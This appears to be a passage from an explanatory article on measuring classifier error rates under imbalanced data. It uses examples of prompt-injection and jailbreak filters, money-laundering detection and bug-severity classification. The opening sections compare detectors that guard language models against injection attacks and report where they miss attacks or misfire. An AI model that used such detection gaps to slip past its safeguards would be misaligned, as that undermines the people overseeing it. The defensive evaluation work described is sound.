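The comparison somewhat favours the PromptShield models because many of the attacks in their training and test prompts followed the same four strategies, even though the prompts came from different datasets. PromptGuard's developers had reported a TPR of 71% at an FPR of 1% on their own data, compared with 12.8% in this comparison.

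PromptGuard's FPR also varies widely between tests. It was 73% in Li and Liu's study but 2.9% in Jacob and colleagues' study at the default threshold of 0.5. The two studies used different prompts, but the choice of label may matter more. PromptGuard has separate labels for injections and jailbreaks. Jacob and colleagues found that it classified even "hello!" as an injection and, on the advice of PromptGuard's developers, counted only the jailbreak label.

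A threshold that gives the right FPR on one kind of negative may not do so on another. Jacob and colleagues trained one version of their filter without chatbot requests and set its threshold for an FPR of 0.05% on application requests. Its FPR on chatbot requests was 0.32%, compared with 0.06% for a version that had also trained on chatbot requests.

They chose their main thresholds on the test prompts themselves and acknowledge that they should have used separate validation data. The strictest threshold is especially uncertain because, even if all 24,000 test prompts had been harmless, an FPR of 0.05% would mean only 12 false positives.

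### Sampling negatives and weighting them

Running a large test set through a prompted model is expensive, so *AMLworld-Compact* (Nitarach, Ngampornsukswadi and colleagues, 2026) uses two smaller samples to test money-laundering detection in simulated bank data. The larger sample is drawn from 1,015,669 test transactions, of which 1,251 (0.12%) are illicit. It contains all the illicit transactions and 2,502 sampled from the legitimate ones.

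They did not sample the legitimate transactions evenly. They kept all 363 that had received fairly high scores from trained models, because these were the likeliest false positives, and drew 713 from each of three groups of more than 330,000 others. If a legitimate transaction $i$ had a probability $p_i$ of entering the sample, it stands for $1/p_i$ transactions in the full set. The estimated number of false positives is therefore

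$$\widehat{\text{FP}} = \sum_{\text{flagged negatives}} \frac{1}{p_i}.$$

Each of the 363 difficult transactions has a weight of 1, and each of the others has a weight of about 470 to 480. This weighting lets the sample include many difficult negatives without inflating the FPR.

Nitarach and colleagues tested seven open-weight language models, with and without 12 worked examples in the prompt. The table compares some of them with two trained boosted-tree models, whose scores the researchers averaged.

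| Classifier | F1 on the sample, unweighted | Estimated F1 on the full test |
|---|---|---|
| Flag everything | 50.0% | 0.246% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, zero-shot | 49.9% | 0.246% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, with examples | 50.6% | 0.251% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, with examples | 48.5% | 0.253% |
| Boosted trees, trained | 68.1% | 68.1% |

Flagging every transaction gives an F1 of 50%, so that score is not evidence of skill. The language models' precision on the full test was between 0.94 and 1.03 times the prevalence, so their flags were hardly more useful than picking transactions at random. GPT-OSS-120B's over-prediction ratio was about 3 on the sample and 810 on the full test. Weighting also changed which language model ranked first, although the differences are too small to mean much.

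These results don't show that prompted models cannot detect money laundering. The prompts described a network of transactions without saying which one to judge, and 324 of the 3,753 prompts left that transaction out. Even when the prompt included the transaction, the models given examples flagged 61% to 97% of the legitimate ones, so omission alone cannot explain the false positives. The boosted trees had an easier task because their inputs counted known laundering patterns and their threshold was chosen using the test labels.

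The weights can also make estimates unstable. The boosted trees caught 711 illicit transactions and had 127 false positives, all among the difficult cases. If they had flagged one of the other sampled transactions, its weight would have added about 470 false positives to the estimate and lowered precision from 85% to about 54%. In tests with trained models, the sampling method estimated F1 to within about 3 points on average, but the confidence intervals were 27 to 55 points wide.

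The method reduces the number of model calls, but not the amount of labelling. Nitarach and colleagues could keep every illicit transaction because the simulation had labelled them all, but it is rarely possible to label every illicit transaction in real traffic.

### What a balanced test of bug reports may hide

*Bug Severity Classification with Fine-Tuned Open LLMs* (Kanatov, Bayan and Boranbayev, 2026) compares classifiers that sort software bug reports into four levels of severity. The researchers fully finetuned CodeBERT and used LoRA for the two larger models. Their test had 2,000 reports, with about 500 at each level. The pool they drew these from was 48.6% Major, 26.3% Critical, 18.5% Minor and 6.6% Trivial, and they reweighted the results to that mix.

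| Finetuned model | Macro-F1, balanced | Macro-F1, reweighted | Precision on Trivial, balanced | Precision on Trivial, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.526 | 0.517 | 72% | 42% |
| CodeBERT | 0.518 | 0.462 | 66% | 33% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.485 | 0.405 | 54% | 24% |

On the balanced test, Llama 3 and CodeBERT scored too close together to tell which was better. After reweighting, Llama 3 led by 0.055, with a 95% interval from 0.029 to 0.081. The balanced test may therefore hide a real advantage. Llama 3 labeled fewer reports Trivial, which helps when few reports are Trivial, and many of the reports it got wrong were mislabeled as Major, the most common level in the pool.

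With more than two classes, reweighting also changes the mix of negatives for each class. With Trivial as the positive class, Qwen's FPR was 24% on the balanced test but would be about 18% in the pool, because Qwen often mistook Minor reports for Trivial and Minor reports are a smaller share of the pool's negatives.

The pool also differs from the real stream of reports because Kanatov and colleagues left out reports with the severity "normal", which make up 67% of the full collection, and feature requests, which make up another 13%. The models cannot answer "normal", so they would mislabel every "normal" report, and no weighting can show how they would handle these reports. Kanatov and colleagues therefore call their result an estimate that only a test with the natural mix can confirm.

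Balancing also duplicated some reports. The target was 5,000 Trivial reports, but the pool had only 4,778 different ones, so some had to appear more than once. Across all levels, 8% of the reports in the full test set had the same text as a training report. Removing these lowered the macro-F1 of simple word-based classifiers by up to 0.031 and that of the finetuned language models by no more than 0.007.

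### What to report

The results of any such test depend on choices that readers cannot see unless the developer states them, such as the threshold. In the study of hijacked agents, a neural network had a threshold meant to catch 80% of attacks but caught only 68% on the test data. Developers should report what the threshold was meant to achieve and which data they used to set it, which should be separate from the test data.

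How the scoring software handles unusable answers also affects the error rates. Kanatov and colleagues' software recorded "Minor" whenever an answer named no severity level. The two zero-shot models appeared to label about two thirds of the reports Minor, but nobody saved the raw answers, so it is unclear how many of those labels the models actually gave. In the money-laundering test, Qwen3.5-27B gave no answer to 38.7% of the prompts with examples, mostly because the prompts were too long. The scoring software counted these as "legitimate", which made the model look less likely to flag laundering than it was.

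The following example shows what a report on the abuse filter could contain. The live results are invented, and the brackets give 95% intervals.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Label mix in training | 50% abusive |
| Label mix in the benchmark | 50% abusive |
| Label mix in deployment | About 5% abusive, from a labelled random sample |
| TPR | 90% (88–92%) on 1,000 abusive benchmark messages |
| FPR on the benchmark | 10% (8–12%) on 1,000 harmless messages |
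| FPR on fresh negatives from deployment | 14% (12–16%) on 1,900 harmless messages |
| Precision at 1%, 5% and 20% prevalence | 6%, 25% and 62%, using the FPR on fresh negatives |
| Threshold | 0.5, the default, fixed before testing |
| Unusable answers | None |

For a prompted model, the exact instruction and model version take the place of the training label mix. Reporting precision at several prevalences lets other developers find the figure for the prevalence closest to that of their own traffic, though they still have to measure the false positive rate on their own negatives.
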